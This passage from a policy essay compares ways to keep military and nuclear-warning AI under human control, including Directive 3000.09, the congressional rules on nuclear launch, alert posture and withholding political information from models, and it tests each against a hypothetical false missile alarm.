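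Here f is how quickly a kind of behaviour changes. Slow components include the mission's aim and policy constraints, and fast ones include reactions to a vehicle that has just appeared. The commander sets the weights in advance. A high weight on the slow components and a low weight on the fast ones would keep a drone from leaving its mission to chase a tempting target. The proposal is conceptual, and it is hard to turn an aim like "don't widen the war" into a number. The commander would also have to tell the software something about the aims that withholding would keep from it.

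The last technical approach is monitoring for system failure. Michael Santoro, also writing for the Modern War Institute, wants operators to look for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing individual decisions. Suppose targeting software normally marks 2% of the vehicles in a district as hostile, and one morning marks 15%. An operator could pause it without knowing which vehicles it had misjudged. This requires many decisions to compare, so it could work for targeting software but not for nuclear warning, which produces too few.

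### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Santoro points out, it neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every use of force, and it does not specify when the human judgment must occur.

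A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

Much of the debate about the update is over definitions. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says people usually apply this definition to drones and munitions, and wants it to cover the software that commands them too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would cover weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own. Because of the word "or", a system that only identified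 targets could count as autonomous.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to clarify the meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would track failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work against adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

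None of these rules restricts what political information a system may receive. A military could comply with all of them whether it gave its software every diplomatic cable it had or none.

### Rules on nuclear launch

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared as policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The section, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, also describes opportunities for AI to make early warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while keeping the final authorisation under human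 control.

Section 1638 is a statement of policy with no penalties or inspections, and the word "execution" limits its reach. In July 2024 Senator Ed Markey had proposed a stronger version, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3035* (2024), that would have kept a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Section 1638 does not mention informing, the stage at which a warning model or planning assistant has most of its influence. General Cotton's promise to the Senate in March 2025 used almost the same words as Markey's amendment, but a commander's testimony doesn't have the force of law.

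Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and, according to the American account, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked section 1638 to this position. The US-China statement is a political commitment that does not define human control and gives neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

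The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, a ban the committee left out. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act. The act was not yet law on 8 December 2026, the date of the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

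### More time to decide

A government can also change its alert posture, meaning how quickly it is ready to launch. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, estimates that launch on warning could leave the United States less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A government that dropped launch on warning could wait until an attack had landed or failed to appear. It could also store warheads apart from missiles, so that preparing a launch would take hours or days. In September 1991, for instance, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older land-based missiles off alert.

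There are two main objections to taking weapons off alert. Missiles in silos might be destroyed before they could be launched. And if both sides had taken weapons off alert, either one might rush to put them back on alert in a crisis, which the other could mistake for preparations to attack. The first objection is weaker for a country with missile submarines at sea, because an attacker would struggle to find them all.

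AI Frontiers warns, however, that boost-glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce decision time to less than ten minutes, and recommends making them a priority for arms control. Higgins wants warning centres to use any time AI saves to improve decisions rather than speed them up.

### An alarm with ten minutes to decide

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a severe crisis when one of them receives an alarm. Its president has ten minutes to decide whether to launch the country's land-based missiles. A screen shows a 99.99% chance of attack and a recommendation to launch. As in the earlier example, that figure comes from a likelihood ratio of 9,900 and training data in which half the cases were attacks. With a crisis prior of 1 in 10,000, the correct figure is about 50%. Because the government considers a mistaken launch far worse than a missed attack,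 it again wants odds of more than 100 to 1 before launching. The alarm is in fact false, and ground radars will show this in 12 minutes.

If human approval is the only limit, the result depends on whether anybody asks what 99.99% means. A president who accepts the figure without question will launch. A two-person rule gives a second official the chance to ask, but it fails if both officials trust what the same screen shows.

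A technical limit would stop the model from sending the launch order itself, and a ban on automated launch would forbid the government from letting it do so. With either in place, no missile would launch if the president did nothing for ten minutes. But neither would change the figure on the screen, so a president who believed it could still order a launch.

Constraints set beforehand could correct the figure. If engineers had programmed in the crisis prior and the threshold of 100 to 1, the system would report 50% and recommend waiting. This takes seconds and doesn't depend on a frightened official, but it works only if engineers chose a sensible prior, perhaps years earlier, and somebody has told the system there is a crisis. Monitoring would probably be too slow because a single alarm doesn't form a pattern, although a good technician might notice that every detection came from one satellite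 facing the sun.

With withholding, the system would report the ratio of 9,900 and stop until an official entered the chance of an attack that hour. If the official entered 1 in 10,000, the system would give a 50% probability that the attack was real, and the president should wait. If the official panicked and entered 1 in 10, the probability would be 99.9%. The president would have reason to launch, and the safeguard would have contributed to the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Using an estimate recorded before the alarm would reduce this risk, as long as somebody had kept it up to date.

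Longer decision time works best in this example. If the government had no plan to launch before impact, the president could wait 12 minutes and learn from the radars that there were no missiles. But the invented timing makes this option look especially good. If the radars reported after eight minutes, a president who used the full ten minutes could avoid the mistake under any of these arrangements.

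If the attack were real, the government could lose the missiles in its silos under several of these safeguards. A 50% chance is below its threshold, so correctly set constraints and an accurate human estimate would both lead it to hold fire. Waiting for the impact would carry the same risk.

| Limit | What it limits | If the human is inattentive | Resistance to manipulation | Cost in speed | Can outsiders verify it? |
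|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each action | Action | Bad advice can go straight through | Low, because one forgery can fool both the machine and the approver | Seconds to minutes per action | No |
| Two-person rule | Action | The second person may catch the error | Moderate if the two have separate information | Slightly more than one approval | Partly, if inspectors can see the equipment and drills |
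| Technical limits outside the model | Action | Nothing happens without authorisation, but a careless authorisation still works | High against tricking the model into acting, low against deceiving the person | Small for routine actions, larger for serious ones | Hardly, because the code is secret and easy to change |
| Intent built in as constraints | Action | The constraints still apply | Moderate, because an opponent who learns them can exploit them | Very small | Hardly |
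| Monitoring for system failure | Action | The failure continues | Moderate, because gradual tampering may look normal | Small until somebody pauses the system | Only if the military shares its records |
| Ban on automated nuclear launch | Action | A person must still give the order, but may follow bad advice | Low against false warnings | None if people already decide | The law is public, but compliance is not |
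| Longer decision time | Time | Colleagues and other sensors have time to reveal the error | High if a later check can expose the deception | High, by design | Partly, because inspectors can see stored warheads but not war plans |
| Withholding | Knowledge | The system stops if it requires a human estimate, but a thoughtless entry defeats the purpose | High against forged political signals sent to the machine, low against false sensor data or deceived officials | Seconds with preparation, minutes without | Hardly |

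Most of these limits are difficult for outsiders to verify. Even changes in alert posture have become harder to check, because New START, the last treaty that let American and Russian inspectors count warheads on each other's missiles, expired in February 2026. Limits on software are harder still to verify, because a rival could inspect a model one day and not know which files it could read the next.

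How much a limit's credibility abroad matters depends on its purpose. A promise not to automate nuclear launch is partly meant to reassure an opponent, so it loses much of its value if the opponent doesn't believe it. Withholding information from a military AI system is meant to improve a government's own decisions, and could do so even if nobody abroad knew about it. But it would be a poor basis for an arms control agreement.

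### The operator who knows no more than the system

Santoro makes the strongest criticism of human override, using the example of soldiers in a combat zone who see a white van approaching after intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. The usual view is that people should decide, because they can weigh contextual cues such as the van's timing and movements. Santoro replies that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle add them to a model. Otherwise, the person is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue can distort. A situation too unusual for a model with extensive training data is also likely to be difficult for a tired operator.

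Santoro points out that any decision about the van involves a trade-off between missing a real threat and killing innocent people. He argues that commanders should settle that trade-off in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and build their decision into the system. People would still monitor the system for breakdowns. Santoro rejects relying mainly on an operator to override individual decisions while under extreme time pressure and with "no more information than the system itself possesses."

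But if the operator's lack of extra information is part of the problem, one remedy is to give the operator more. Suppose a liaison officer knows that a local doctor drives a white van to a clinic at seven every morning. If the officer tells the operator, the operator has a good reason to overrule the software when it flags the van.

Santoro's obvious reply would be to put the doctor's route into the model. That is clearly right for the van, because the route is protective information and the software may assess hundreds of vehicles before the operator remembers the doctor. The argument is less convincing for judgments about an opponent's intentions. Designers can tune a system for spotting dangerous vans because they can eventually find out which vans were dangerous. Pfaff notes that the usual grounds for trusting a model, such as validation and past performance, are least helpful when it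 assesses enemy intent. Nobody can know the truth in advance, and people may still dispute it afterwards. If designers can't test that part of the system properly, they have less reason to rely on control at the design stage alone.

In Pfaff's opening example, a model flags an odd formation of armoured vehicles, checks it against intelligence reports and refines its analysis of the enemy's intent while soldiers test their own explanations. The humans and the machine have much of the same information, and repeated questioning is used to find mistakes. Pfaff doesn't conclude that information should be withheld from the machine. This approach might work well over several hours, but ten minutes would leave little time for questions, and an official who had already formed a separate judgment might do better.

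Extra information would not make the operator less hurried or stressed, and people often misuse information that only they have. Withholding can partly fit Santoro's framework, because deciding who receives which information is a design decision. The main disagreement is over whether designers should make the system as accurate as possible or accept a less accurate one so that there is a separate check on it.

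### Would a leader ever defer to a machine?

If leaders would never let a machine decide on nuclear war, withholding might be unnecessary. AI Frontiers argues that they never would, mainly on political grounds. Leaders tend to be very confident in their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Any leader who proposed it would face public outrage, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power, and China's system reserves launch authority for the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

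The article adds that armed forces have little use for AI in this decision. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen long in advance, so militaries don't need software to find them quickly. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive about formal delegation. It's hard to imagine a president signing an order that lets software launch missiles, and withholding would add little protection against something so unlikely. The article's claim that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment is also plausible. But a leader's judgment about an alarm depends on what the warning system reports. In 1979 Brzezinski was using his own judgment when he was ready to recommend retaliation, but he was relying on an aide's report of 2,200 incoming missiles, which was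 the result of a computer error.

AI Frontiers itself notes that when time is short, leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came from its first days. During a missile alarm, the machine's assessment would often be the first idea a president heard, and the president could adopt it in good faith while feeling entirely in charge.

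The argument from leaders' pride also applies much less to targeting. An officer who approves hundreds of strikes a day may be happy to accept the software's suggestions, since no single approval is the most important decision of the officer's life.

### Combining the limits

If a state gave up launch on warning, it would have much less reason to withhold information from AI systems that handle nuclear alarms. It would learn that an alarm was false when no missiles arrived, whatever information the system had. A complete ban on AI in warning and nuclear planning would make withholding unnecessary there, because there would be no model to withhold information from. Withholding would still be relevant under a ban on automated launch, which allows AI to inform the person who decides.

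Independent evidence could also replace some of the protection that withholding provides. Higgins recommends that officials always be able to check an AI's conclusions against other sources, and suggests running several models trained on different data. If two models disagree about an alarm, officials have a reason to doubt it even if they have no private information. Running several models would probably be easier than withholding information, and it wouldn't make any of them less accurate. But models that rely on the same satellites or read the same forged cable can make the same mistake. Higgins also wants the warning system to keep working without AI, which would give officials a fallback when the models disagree.

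Withholding combines best with technical limits and a two-person rule. A program outside the model could enforce the wait for an official's estimate. Under a two-person rule, one official could study the sensor evidence, and the other could make the political assessment before seeing any of it. The second official would be less likely to repeat the first one's mistake, and neither could complete the process alone. This would take some training but very little extra time.

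Building intent in beforehand is the hardest limit to combine with withholding, because it requires giving the software the political aims that withholding keeps from it. A military could divide the information by how quickly it changes. Lasting restrictions, such as a ban on strikes in a neutral country, could go into the software as constraints, since they are usually public and a capable model would infer them anyway. Short-lived information, such as this week's ceasefire offer, could stay with the officials. The software would then avoid the most predictable political mistakes, and the officials could concentrate on those it lacked the information to avoid.
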